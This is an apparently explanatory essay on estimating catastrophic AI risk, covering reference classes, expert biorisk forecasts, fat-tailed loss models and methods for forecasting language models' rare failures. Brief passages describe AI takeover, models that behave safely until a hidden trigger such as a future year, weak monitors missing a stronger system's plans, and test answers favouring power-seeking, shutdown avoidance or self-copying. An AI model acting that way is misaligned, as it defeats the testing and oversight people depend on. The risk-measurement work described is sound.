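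Forecasts of when an event will happen can also depend on how the question is phrased. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, asked some questions in the form "by what year is there a 50% chance?" and others in the form "what is the chance within 25 years?" Consistent beliefs would produce matching answers to both forms, but the respondents' answers didn't match. The paper reports no clear guidance in earlier work on which form is more accurate.

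### Choosing a reference class

The procedure's second step requires comparable events, and people disagree about what is comparable to advanced AI. A set of such events is a *reference class*. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected many of them and worked out what each would imply for the probability of human extinction over fifty years of superhuman AI. These are four of the classes:

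| Reference class | Weighted average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Species that died out because a more intelligent one arose | 6.7% | 0–67% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6–6.3% |
| AI incidents so far, extrapolated to 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0–0.10% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0–0.06% |

The highest average is more than a thousand times the lowest. Taking the classes together, Freitas-Groff estimates the probability of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6.

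The figure for inventions shows how little the data contribute. No invention has wiped out humanity, so the historical frequency is zero, and the estimate depends on what the analyst believed before counting. Freitas-Groff starts from a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, a common choice for an unknown probability. After n inventions and no extinctions, the mean is

0.5 / (n + 1).

Counting seven threatening inventions gives 6.3%, and counting eighty gives 0.6%, which is close to the range in the table. The estimate therefore depends on a judgment about which inventions were threatening. A prior that treats every probability as equally likely gives 1/(n + 2) instead, which nearly doubles both numbers. The count of past catastrophes is also biased, because no one would be alive to observe a count above zero.

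Critics call this sort of argument "reference class tennis". One side cites the extinction of the mammoths, the other cites the many inventions that people once feared, and they are back to arguing from intuition. Yudkowsky has complained that people cite a reference class to end a conversation. Freitas-Groff accepts that this happens but thinks reference classes can be a good starting point for discussion. Some classes are more plausible than others, and comparing them shows which one a person must rely on to reach a very high or very low probability.

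Analysts who prefer the animal comparison think that AI's intelligence is what matters and that less intelligent species tend to lose, while those who prefer the inventions think that AI is mainly a technology and that people usually learn to manage technologies. The asteroid comparison is weaker than either, since an asteroid doesn't respond to attempts to deflect it. If an analyst gives the animal class a 20% weight and the asteroid class 80%, her average is 1.3%, nearly all of it from the animals. The practical question is therefore how much weight the animal comparison deserves, because small changes to the asteroid estimate barely affect the average.

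### Conditional questions about biological risk

The clearest example of the third step concerns epidemics. Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 generalist forecasters, for the probability that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. They then asked how the answer would change if AI had various capabilities, and if governments and companies had responded. These are the median expert's answers:

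| Assumption | Risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at fixing problems with lab experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies prevent misuse of their models and sellers of synthetic DNA must screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

An expert who held the first two views could give the virology result a probability of at most 20%, since 20% × 1.5% is already 0.3%. If she gave it 10%, the risk without it would have to be 0.17%. A probability this low fits the experts' views on timing, since most of them didn't expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030.

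The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 model matched a top team on the test within a few months, by April 2025. Applying the forecasts mechanically would then raise the estimate from 0.3% to 1.5%.

A later survey suggests that experts don't apply their own conditional estimates in this way. After o3 had passed the test, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about an outbreak in 2028. An outbreak counted if it caused 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Including damage should make the event slightly more likely, yet the median was again 0.3%. The panel was different, so this doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. But an expert surprised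 by an early result can either raise her estimate of the risk or decide that the test was less important than she had thought. A conditional question should therefore specify a date by which the capability arrives, and the analyst should ask again once it does.

The same survey tested the final step of the procedure, re-estimation. The nonprofit Active Site had run a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work related to making a virus. Of those who could use AI models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%. The virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%, although the groups were small and the differences between them could be chance.

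When 65 of the forecasters saw the results three months later, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This modest response seems reasonable, since the trial tested only one obstacle to an attack and used models that are now more than a year old. The forecasters gave a higher median estimate, 1.3%, for the case where half the novices using AI complete the tasks in a future trial.

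GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* also estimates the size of the loss. It estimates that a certain improvement in what science undergraduates can do with AI's help would raise the annual probability of an epidemic started by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6%, adding about 10,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.5-percentage-point increase gives an average of about 2 million deaths per epidemic, which readers can dispute separately from the probabilities.

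### Giving the pace of progress a distribution

Conditional estimates are useful only if the analyst can say how probable the conditions are. For the pace of AI progress, the analyst could start with METR's measure of the length of task that AI can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that this length has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months when the AI has to succeed 80% of the time.

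Suppose an analyst turns these into three states, with the weights and the risks below invented for illustration:

| Doubling time | Weight | Growth in task length over two years | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 25% | about 300-fold | 4% |
| 4 months | 50% | 64-fold | 1% |
| 7 months | 25% | about 11-fold | 0.5% |

The overall probability is the weighted average, 1.6%. Using only the middle row would understate it at 1%. Averaging the doubling times first is also a mistake, because their mean of about 4.5 months implies 41-fold growth in two years, while the mean of the three growth figures is about 109-fold. The fastest state pulls up the average because growth compounds.

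The weights have to be the same for every risk in the model. If a biologist assumes 89 days without saying so and a security researcher assumes seven months, they are describing different futures, and no formula can combine their answers properly. The analyst should give both experts the same written description of each state.

Future progress could fall outside the range of these three past trends, though. The 89-day and seven-month figures share some data, because the longer series includes the recent models. METR also regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, so the pace in late 2026 is uncertain. A better distribution would assign some probability to progress stalling and some to it speeding up as AI takes over more of the research.

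Forecasts made in 2026 suggest how wide a range to use. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at roughly 60%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans...* (May 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that its median expert gives AGI an 80% chance of existing before 2100 and, if it does, expects it in 2050, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050. These forecasts concern different events, so they can't be compared directly, but someone who believes Clark's should put much more weight on the fast state than someone who believes the median expert's. The slower forecast should be treated with caution, because the Forecasting Research Institute's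 *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that participants in the 2022 tournament, especially superforecasters, had underestimated AI progress.

### Turning a range into a distribution

To use an expert's range in a calculation, the analyst has to fit a curve to it. A *Beta distribution* covers the values from 0 to 1, which makes it suitable for an uncertain probability. It has two parameters, a and b, and its mean is a/(a + b). If the expert's mean is m and her standard deviation, a measure of spread, is s, then

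a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1.

For a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 5%, this gives a + b = 35, so a is 3.5 and b is 31.5. The expert is about as sure as if she had started with no opinion and then seen 35 cases, of which 3.5 ended badly. If she has no comparable evidence, the analyst might ask why her range is so narrow.

A *lognormal distribution* is one whose logarithm follows a normal distribution. It suits quantities that range over many orders of magnitude, such as the number of deaths. If L and U are the expert's 5th and 95th percentiles,

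median = √(L × U), σ = ln(U/L)/3.29, mean = median × exp(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. A range of 0.1% to 10% has a median of 1% and a mean of 2.7%. But a lognormal has no upper limit. With a range of 1% to 50%, it puts about 1.3% of its weight on probabilities above 100%.

The choice of curve can affect the result more than the expert's estimates do. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the risk of an outbreak in 2028 below 0.005%, and a quarter put it above 1%. If an analyst takes that spread as her own uncertainty and fits a lognormal to the two figures, its mean is 158%, which is impossible for a probability. A Beta distribution with a of about 0.21 and b of about 21 fits them just as well and has a mean of 1%. Neither curve matches the forecasters' median of 0.3%, since the lognormal's median is 0.07% and the Beta's is 0.13%.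 It is therefore worth asking for a third number, even if it only shows that the curve is wrong.

An expert who is torn between 1% and 19% may give a median of 10%, and a smooth curve fitted to her three numbers will then put most of its weight on values she thinks are wrong. Three numbers for each of two risks also leave out whether the risks rise and fall together, which is another reason to ask about both under the same states of their shared driver.

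The most serious omission is the part of an expert's distribution above the highest percentile she is asked for. GovAI asked six subject experts and five superforecasters to review its estimate by giving their own 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, and many other studies use the same three. Suppose an expert's 95th percentile for the probability of a catastrophe is 10%. The last 5% of her belief could lie just above 10%, where it adds half a percentage point to the mean, or near 80%, where it adds four points. If her median is 1%, that last 5% could easily account for most of her mean. The analyst can find out by also asking what she would expect the true figure to be if it turned out to be above her 95th percentile.

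## Extrapolating to rare behaviour and very large losses

Historical losses raise the same problem as the top of an expert's range, because a few enormous disasters cause most of the deaths, and any set of records includes very few of them. An analyst has to extrapolate from smaller disasters to estimate the chance of one larger than any on record. Studying AI systems also requires extrapolation, since testing a model on a few thousand requests will probably not reveal a failure that happens once in a million requests.

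### Pareto tails

The simplest fat-tailed model is the *Pareto distribution*. If losses greater than some size u follow it, the probability that such a loss is also greater than x is

P(X > x | X > u) = (u/x)^α,

where α is the tail index. Multiplying the loss by ten always divides the exceedance probability by 10^α, whether the loss grows from 1,000 deaths to 10,000 or from 100 million to 1 billion.

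The table shows how much the tail index matters when all we know about a disaster's size is that it has killed more than 1 million people. The table caps losses at 8 billion deaths, roughly the world's population.

| Tail index | Probability of more than 1 billion deaths | Mean number of deaths | Share of the mean from disasters above 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 1 million | 2 million | 0.1% |
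| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 million | 31% |
| 0.5 | 1 in 32 | 178 million | 83% |

Three analysts could agree on how often disasters kill a million people and still disagree by a factor of 89 about the mean death toll. Without the cap at 8 billion, the mean would be αu/(α − 1) for an index α above 1, and infinite for an index of 1 or less.

When the tail is this fat, the average of past losses is a poor estimate of the true mean. If an analyst has records of ten disasters that follow the last row of the table, there is a 73% chance that none of them killed more than 1 billion people. In that case, she can expect an average of about 32 million deaths, less than a fifth of the true mean. If one of the ten did kill more than 1 billion, that disaster alone adds at least 100 million to the average. Her estimate will therefore usually be much too low and occasionally much too high.

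### Fitting the tail

*Extreme value theory* is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a set of data. Dutch engineers have used it to decide how high to build dykes. Its most useful result here is a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, which covers a wide range of distributions. Once the threshold u is high enough, the amount by which losses exceed it approximately follows the *generalized Pareto distribution*:

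P(X − u > w | X > u) = (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. When the tail is fat, ξ is 1 divided by the tail index. When ξ is zero, the tail is thin and exponential, and when ξ is negative, the loss has a maximum possible size. The analyst can therefore fit the tail without knowing the shape of the rest of the distribution.

She starts by choosing the threshold. If it is too low, ordinary events distort the fit, and if it is too high, she has too few events left. One common aid is a graph of the average excess over each possible threshold, which rises in a straight line where the tail is Pareto. She then finds the values of ξ and σ that make the observed excesses most probable. If k of her n records are above the threshold, the probability of a loss greater than x is

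P(X > x) = (k/n) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Deaths present an extra difficulty, because the formula for a fat tail has no upper limit and the world's population does. Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, get round this by stretching the data. If H is the world's population, L the smallest loss they consider and Y the number of deaths, they work with

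Z = L − H × ln((H − Y)/(H − L)).

This hardly changes the losses that have happened. With a population of 7.2 billion, the 73 million deaths of the Second World War become about 73.4 million. But a loss of 7.1 billion becomes about 31 billion, and a loss of everyone becomes infinite. Cirillo and Taleb fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the stretched values, then convert the result back into deaths. The mean is now finite, and they call it the *shadow mean* because the records don't show it directly.

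### Tail indices from past disasters

Cirillo and Taleb applied the method to wars, along with mass killings by dictatorships such as Stalin's and Mao's. In a later paper, Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, did the same for epidemics. These are their results, with 95% ranges calculated from their standard errors:

| | Wars | Epidemics |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 565 with more than 3,000 deaths, 1–2015 AD | 72 with more than 1,000 deaths, 429 BC–2020 |
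| Threshold | 25,000 deaths | about 200,000 deaths |
| Events above the threshold | 331 | 25 |
| Tail index | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| 95% range | 0.57–0.80 | 0.38–1.66 |

Both indices are below 1, so each mean would be infinite if deaths were not capped at the size of the population. For epidemics above the threshold, the shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths, while the recorded average is 13.9 million. For wars, Cirillo and Taleb convert each death toll to the same share of today's population. The shadow mean for wars with more than 145,000 rescaled deaths is 36.9 million, about twice the recorded average.

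The two indices are close, but the second study is not an independent check on the first, because the same two people used the same method. The epidemic index is also based on only 25 events. Under their estimates, an epidemic big enough to be on the list has about a 1.6% chance of killing more than 100 million people and a 0.4% chance of killing more than 1 billion. Moving the shape parameter by one standard error in either direction, with everything else fixed, changes the 0.4% to 0.07% or 1.0%. This fifteenfold range doesn't include uncertainty about whether medieval plagues are a good guide to modern ones.

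The historical death tolls are uncertain. Estimates for the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million. Scaled to today's population, the middle estimate of 13 million becomes nearly 390 million. Historians also group long series of campaigns, such as the Mongol invasions, under one name, which makes some old wars look larger than they were. The fit seems to hold despite these problems. When Cirillo and Taleb removed up to a tenth of the wars above the threshold at random, the index stayed below 1 in more than 99% of 100,000 trials, but resampling can't correct an error that affects all the old records in the same way.

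The same data show that a long period without a major war is weak evidence that the risk has fallen. Wars with more than 5 million deaths began 93 years apart on average. If they happen at random at that rate, the chance of going sixty years without one is about 52%. In a section of *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, Cirillo concludes that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically. The record for advanced AI is far shorter than sixty years.

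Other data suggest a somewhat thinner tail. Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* measures wars, famines, epidemics and other disasters by the share of humanity they killed. Since 1500, eleven have killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about one every fifty years. The frequency of disasters that kill at least a given share of humanity is roughly inversely proportional to that share, which corresponds to a tail index of 1. Disasters that kill at least 10% should then happen once every five centuries, which gives a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years. With an index of 0.63, the same starting rate would give about 11%.

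Steinhardt found fewer disasters with death rates below 1% than the pattern predicts. Historians may have failed to record some of these smaller disasters, or the true distribution may be lognormal, with a tail that keeps getting steeper. A Pareto tail is hard to distinguish from a lognormal one in these data, even though the two can give very different probabilities for a disaster larger than any on record.

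The evidence on cyberattacks is divided in the same way. Maillart and Sornette, in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (2010), found a tail index of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data each breach exposed. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest later found, in *Hype and Heavy Tails*, that a lognormal distribution fitted the sizes of American data breaches well. Neither result is directly about financial losses. If the cost of a breach grows with the square root of the number of people affected, a breach a hundred times as large costs ten times as much. An index of 0.7 for people affected then becomes 1.4 for cost, which makes the mean loss finite.

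### Whether these figures apply to AI

The figures for epidemics are the most relevant to AI. If a terrorist uses an AI model to make a virus, the number of deaths depends much more on how the virus spreads and how people respond than on where the terrorist got help. The historical tail is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating the size of the loss, though not how often such attacks happen. A designer could choose a more dangerous virus than nature usually produces, which would raise the estimate, but modern medicine could stop an outbreak that would have killed millions in 1350, which would lower it. We can't tell from the historical records which effect is stronger.

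The cyber data are less useful because they describe stolen records, whereas a cyberattack becomes a catastrophe by disrupting power, water or hospitals. Applying the tail index from stolen records to these disruptions assumes that the probability of larger losses falls at the same rate for both.

Extrapolation could fail altogether for an AI system that escapes human control. A system that tries to take over and fails may do limited damage, and one that succeeds may kill nearly everyone, with few outcomes in between. If incidents that kill more than 1 million people follow a Pareto distribution with an index of 1, there is 1 chance in 8,000 that such an incident kills all 8 billion. That is too low by a factor of 80 if 1% of these incidents end in a takeover that kills everyone, and too high if takeover is impossible. Freitas-Groff's estimate of 0.07% for human extinction, which extrapolated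 from the AI incidents so far, has this weakness. It seems better to give takeover its own branch in an event tree and keep the Pareto tail for disasters that grow by spreading.

Steinhardt argues that AI resembles the historical causes of catastrophe because it can copy itself, as a pathogen does, and many AI systems might work together, as armies do. But many new technologies have appeared over the centuries, and none caused a disaster on this scale. Historical frequencies give a 5% chance of losing a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and Steinhardt expects AI to add 10 percentage points. Two-thirds of the resulting 15% is therefore his judgement about AI.

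Some researchers have tried to derive the tail from theory instead. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models a quantity, such as the computing power behind a system, that varies at random. When the quantity crosses a threshold, the system jumps into a harmful state, and the loss grows as a power of the distance past the threshold. If the loss is proportional to that distance, it has the same tail index as the quantity, and if it is proportional to the square of the distance, it has half that index. This version of the model therefore produces a Pareto tail only if the quantity already has one, and Perrier has no data showing that it does.

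His main theorem also assumes that the distance needed to cause a loss shrinks to zero as the loss grows, but in his worked example the distance grows. In that case, the probability of crossing the threshold is only an upper limit on the probability of an enormous loss, which could be far lower.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

A fat tail can also come from the analyst's ignorance. The economist Martin Weitzman explained how in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). Suppose a quantity Y has a normal distribution with a known mean μ and an unknown variance 1/h. The probability density of Y, given h, is proportional to √h × exp(−h(y − μ)²/2).

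The analyst has seen n values of Y, with an average squared distance of s² from the mean. If she began with no idea of even the order of magnitude of the standard deviation, her belief about h is now proportional to h^(n/2 − 1) × exp(−ns²h/2). To predict the next value of Y, she multiplies the two expressions and adds up the results over every possible h, which gives

p(y) ∝ (1 + (y − μ)²/(ns²))^(−(n + 1)/2).

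This is a Student-t distribution with n degrees of freedom. Far from the mean, its exceedance probability falls as a power of the distance, so it has a Pareto tail with index n. The tail is fat even though the normal distribution has a thin tail for any given h, because the analyst can't rule out that the standard deviation is much larger than it has looked so far. Nearly all of the probability of an extreme value comes from that possibility.

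The difference is very large when there are few observations. Suppose one kind of disaster has a median death toll of 10,000, and each standard deviation on a logarithmic scale multiplies the toll by ten. A disaster that kills more than 1 billion people is then more than five standard deviations above the median.

| What the analyst knows | Probability of more than 1 billion deaths |
|---|---|
| The standard deviation exactly | 1 in 3.5 million |
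| An estimate from 10 past disasters | 1 in 3,700 |
| An estimate from 4 past disasters | 1 in 270 |

An analyst who fits a lognormal curve to four disasters and assumes the fitted spread is the true spread understates the risk by a factor of about 13,000.

Weitzman applied this to climate change, where Y is the logarithm of the ratio of future consumption to today's. In a standard economic model, the value of an extra unit of consumption is proportional to exp(−ηY), where η measures risk aversion, so it is worth more to people who have less. The average of this value is finite if Y is normal but infinite if Y has a Student-t distribution, because the value grows exponentially as Y falls while the probability shrinks only as a power of |Y|. An infinite average would mean that society should sacrifice almost everything now to have slightly more in the worst possible future.

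Weitzman avoided an infinite answer by setting a minimum level of consumption, based on how much people will pay to reduce their risk of death. His "dismal theorem" states that the average grows without limit as this minimum approaches zero. A cost-benefit analysis can then depend mainly on the minimum the analyst chooses, and there is very little evidence to guide that choice.

William Nordhaus, another economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only if the distribution has a fat tail and the value of extra consumption rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. Someone who accepted both conditions would pay any amount to remove a tiny chance of losing everything, such as the chance of an asteroid impact, and societies don't behave like that. Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that once there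 is a limit on how much extra consumption can be worth, a thin-tailed distribution can justify as much spending as a fat-tailed one.

These replies are convincing about the infinite answer. Expected deaths from AI can't be infinite, because at most about 8 billion people can die. (Counting future generations raises this limit enormously and makes the estimate depend on how many people the analyst thinks there would have been.) But the replies don't refute the first half of Weitzman's argument. A spread estimated from a handful of cases still produces a much fatter tail than the fitted curve has, and every estimate of AI losses relies on a handful of cases at best.

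### What a clean test shows

Developers can at least test the behaviour of AI systems many times. Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about

3/n

at 95% confidence, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.03%. A model that handles a million requests a day could have a failure rate that high and fail 300 times a day.

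The bound is higher when the tests resemble each other. Suppose the 10,000 tests consist of 100 variations on each of 100 requests, and results for the same request have a correlation of 0.1. By the effective-number formula, the tests are equivalent to 10,000/10.9, or about 917, independent tests, and the bound rises from 0.03% to 0.33%. If all variations on a request always gave the same result, there would be only 100 independent tests and the bound would be 3%. The 0.33% figure is approximate because the formula applies to averages rather than to runs without a failure, but it reflects the strength of the evidence better than 0.03% does.

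Most evaluations also sample only one or a few answers per question, although a language model's answers can vary because its words are generated partly at random. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Repetition can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more after about 1,000 attempts per request.

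### Forecasting a model's rarest failures

Developers can use the small probabilities of rare behaviours to forecast a failure before it happens. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's *elicitation probability* as the probability that it produces a particular behaviour. A request that has never produced a harmful answer in testing may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and another may have one of 1 in 10 million. A developer can measure these probabilities for a few hundred requests and use extreme value theory to estimate the highest among many thousands.

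For each request with elicitation probability p, the team calculates a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p does. If the scores have one of the standard types of tail in extreme value theory, named after Emil Gumbel, the logarithm of the share of requests with a score above ψ falls in a straight line. The team fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. In terms of the original probabilities, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p for the worst request by the same factor.

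Suppose the worst of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 million, and the worst of 1,000 has 1 in a million. The exponent has fallen from 8 to 6, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by 0.75. The worst of 10,000 should then have an exponent of 4.5, or 1 in about 32,000, and the worst of 100,000 an exponent of about 3.4, or 1 in about 2,400.

The team tested the method on several of Anthropic's Claude models with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the ones that missed were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.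 A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the scores instead of just the highest ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the probability, which is the more dangerous error here, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method.

Forecasts of misaligned behaviour were much closer, with an average error of only 0.06 orders of magnitude. The team varied a model's instructions about what kind of assistant to be, then measured how likely it was to choose answers that involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. But these were multiple-choice questions with two answers, and a model that picks the worrying answer might not act that way in real use.

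Jones and colleagues also point out that the risk can be high even when every elicitation probability is low. If a million requests each have a 1 in a million chance of producing a harmful answer, the probability of at least one is 63%.

There are reasons to be cautious about these forecasts. The line depends on ten points, so a few unusual requests can tilt it. In most of the experiments, the team measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same instructions. They never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000. They think the method would extend to billions of requests, but checking this would take an enormous amount of compute.

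Measuring a small elicitation probability by sampling the model directly also takes many answers, and Angell and colleagues found a way to use fewer with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect answers from that, and correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer x counts as p(x)/q(x) of an answer, where p(x) is its probability under the original model and q(x) is its probability under the unsafe version. Suppose half of the unsafe version's answers are harmful, and each of those is 5,000 times less likely to come from the original. The original's rate of harmful answers is then 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers sampled directly from the original would probably include no harmful ones.

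The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force to reach similar estimates. It requires access to the model's weights and relies on another AI model to classify answers as harmful. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* describes a related method: blend the model with one that fails more often, measure the failure rate of the blends, and extrapolate back to the original. The relation between blend and failure rate was observed empirically and, according to the post, may not hold elsewhere.

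### Estimating a failure without finding one

All of these methods need some harmful outputs as data, even if those outputs come from an altered model. But a system might fail only on inputs too unusual for any search to find. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate the probability of such a failure from the structure of the model. Suppose a failure requires twenty internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of failure is 0.01²⁰, or 1 in 10⁴⁰. That is too small to measure by sampling, but researchers can calculate it once they have identified the features. As with every estimate of a chain, the result depends on the independence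 assumption. If the same inputs activate all twenty features, the probability of failure is 1%.

To do this for a whole network, the center describes the range of inputs with a simple distribution and works out how each layer transforms it. The simplest version approximates the activity in every layer with a normal distribution. A detector, added as the last layer, outputs 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 for anything else, so the distribution of its output gives the probability of catastrophe.

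The center thinks this approach has serious flaws, and one is again a missed dependence. For example, a network's first layer might calculate some complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and its second layer might calculate the same property again and check whether the two answers match. They always do, but if the property is too complicated for the simple distribution to track, the method treats the answers as independent coin tosses and gives a 50% chance of a match. The center hopes to find a method that detects when two parts of a network do the same calculation. The center also has no reliable detector for dangerous plans, since a weaker AI system checking a stronger one's plans might miss them.

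In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested some of these ideas on very small language models, with one to four layers. They chose outputs with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which are rare but common enough to measure by brute force. Two of their four methods used importance sampling to search for inputs that produce the output. The other two recorded the model's internal activity on random inputs and extrapolated to the activity that would produce the output. The importance sampling methods were more accurate.

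This result is disappointing for the center's approach but doesn't settle the matter, because importance sampling works only if its search succeeds. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that for the rarest outputs the search often finds no input that works, and the estimate falls to zero, which is the worst possible mistake for a safety test. Extrapolating from internal activity tends to overestimate the probability of rare events instead. One version splits the activity into uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent, although uncorrelated parts can still become extreme together. In practice this version still tends to overestimate.

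The same paper proposes a compromise called *splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones. To estimate a probability of 1 in a million, an analyst might define six levels of increasingly worrying behaviour, each reached by a tenth of the cases that reached the level before. She can measure each step with a few hundred samples and multiply the results, since each step is conditional on the one before. But the method needs a score that shows whether a harmless output is getting closer to a harmful one, and a model that behaves perfectly until 2032 may give no such sign.

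### When deployment differs from testing

Each of these estimates applies to a particular distribution of inputs. If no input is more than k times as common in real use as in testing, the failure rate can rise by a factor of at most k. When k is 1,000, a rate of 1 in a billion in testing can become at most 1 in a million in real use. This is a good reason to estimate probabilities that seem too small to matter. But if the input that triggers a failure appears once in a billion tests and once in a thousand real requests, a rate of 1 in a billion becomes 1 in 1,000. If the input never appears in testing, the rate measured there puts no upper limit on the rate in real use.

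Angell and colleagues found that rewording a harmful request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They had a separate model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about demeaning people because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. The first of those estimates is too small to check by brute force with 10,000 samples.

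They then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was easier than forecasting real use, because their random split put versions of nearly every original request in both groups. A stricter test would hold back all the versions of some requests, or use requests on subjects the first group didn't cover.

Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and real requests come from the same distribution, and say they did not study what happens when the two differ. Attackers change their methods once they learn what a model refuses, and ordinary users find new uses for more capable models. Either change could make the fitted line useless, even if it predicted the test data perfectly.

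The Alignment Research Center's approach allows testers to use a much wider distribution of inputs, for example by adding random noise to ordinary inputs or by describing everything that a team of attackers might try. The testers don't have to find a dangerous input, but the distribution must give it some probability. Most inputs in a wide distribution may be unrealistic, and a deceptive system could still behave safely until it receives a signal that the testers can't produce, such as the solution to an unsolved mathematical puzzle. To estimate the chance of that failure, the testers would need to have as much information about the system's future inputs as the system has. The center calls this its main hope but doesn't yet have a way to do it.

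More practically, Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to calculate the highest elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as people's requests change. A developer could then see the risk rising and withdraw a model before it fails. This works for dangers that build up over many requests, such as a gradual improvement in attackers' methods, but it gives no warning if a model behaves well until a particular request triggers harmful behaviour.

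## Carrying the uncertainty through to a result

The analyst must now turn her diagram of events and the range for each input into a probability. Putting the mean of each input into the diagram gives the wrong answer when the inputs share a driver, as the covariance formula showed. She can work out the right answer by hand for two inputs and two states of the world, but for thirty inputs she needs *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer draws a value for every input, calculates the result and repeats this many times.

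### The procedure

1. Draw the state of each common driver, once for the whole run.
2. Draw every input from its distribution for that state.
3. Put the inputs into the fault tree, event tree or formula, and calculate the probability of the catastrophe.
4. Save the result, the driver's state and all the inputs.
5. Repeat thousands of times.
6. Average the results to get the probability of the catastrophe, and sort them to get percentiles.

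Suppose a catastrophe happens if terrorists attempt an attack with an AI model's help and the safeguards fail. Both events depend on the pace of AI progress, and all the numbers are invented:

| Pace of progress | Weight | Attempt | Safeguards fail | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25% | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Medium | 50% | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Slow | 25% | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |

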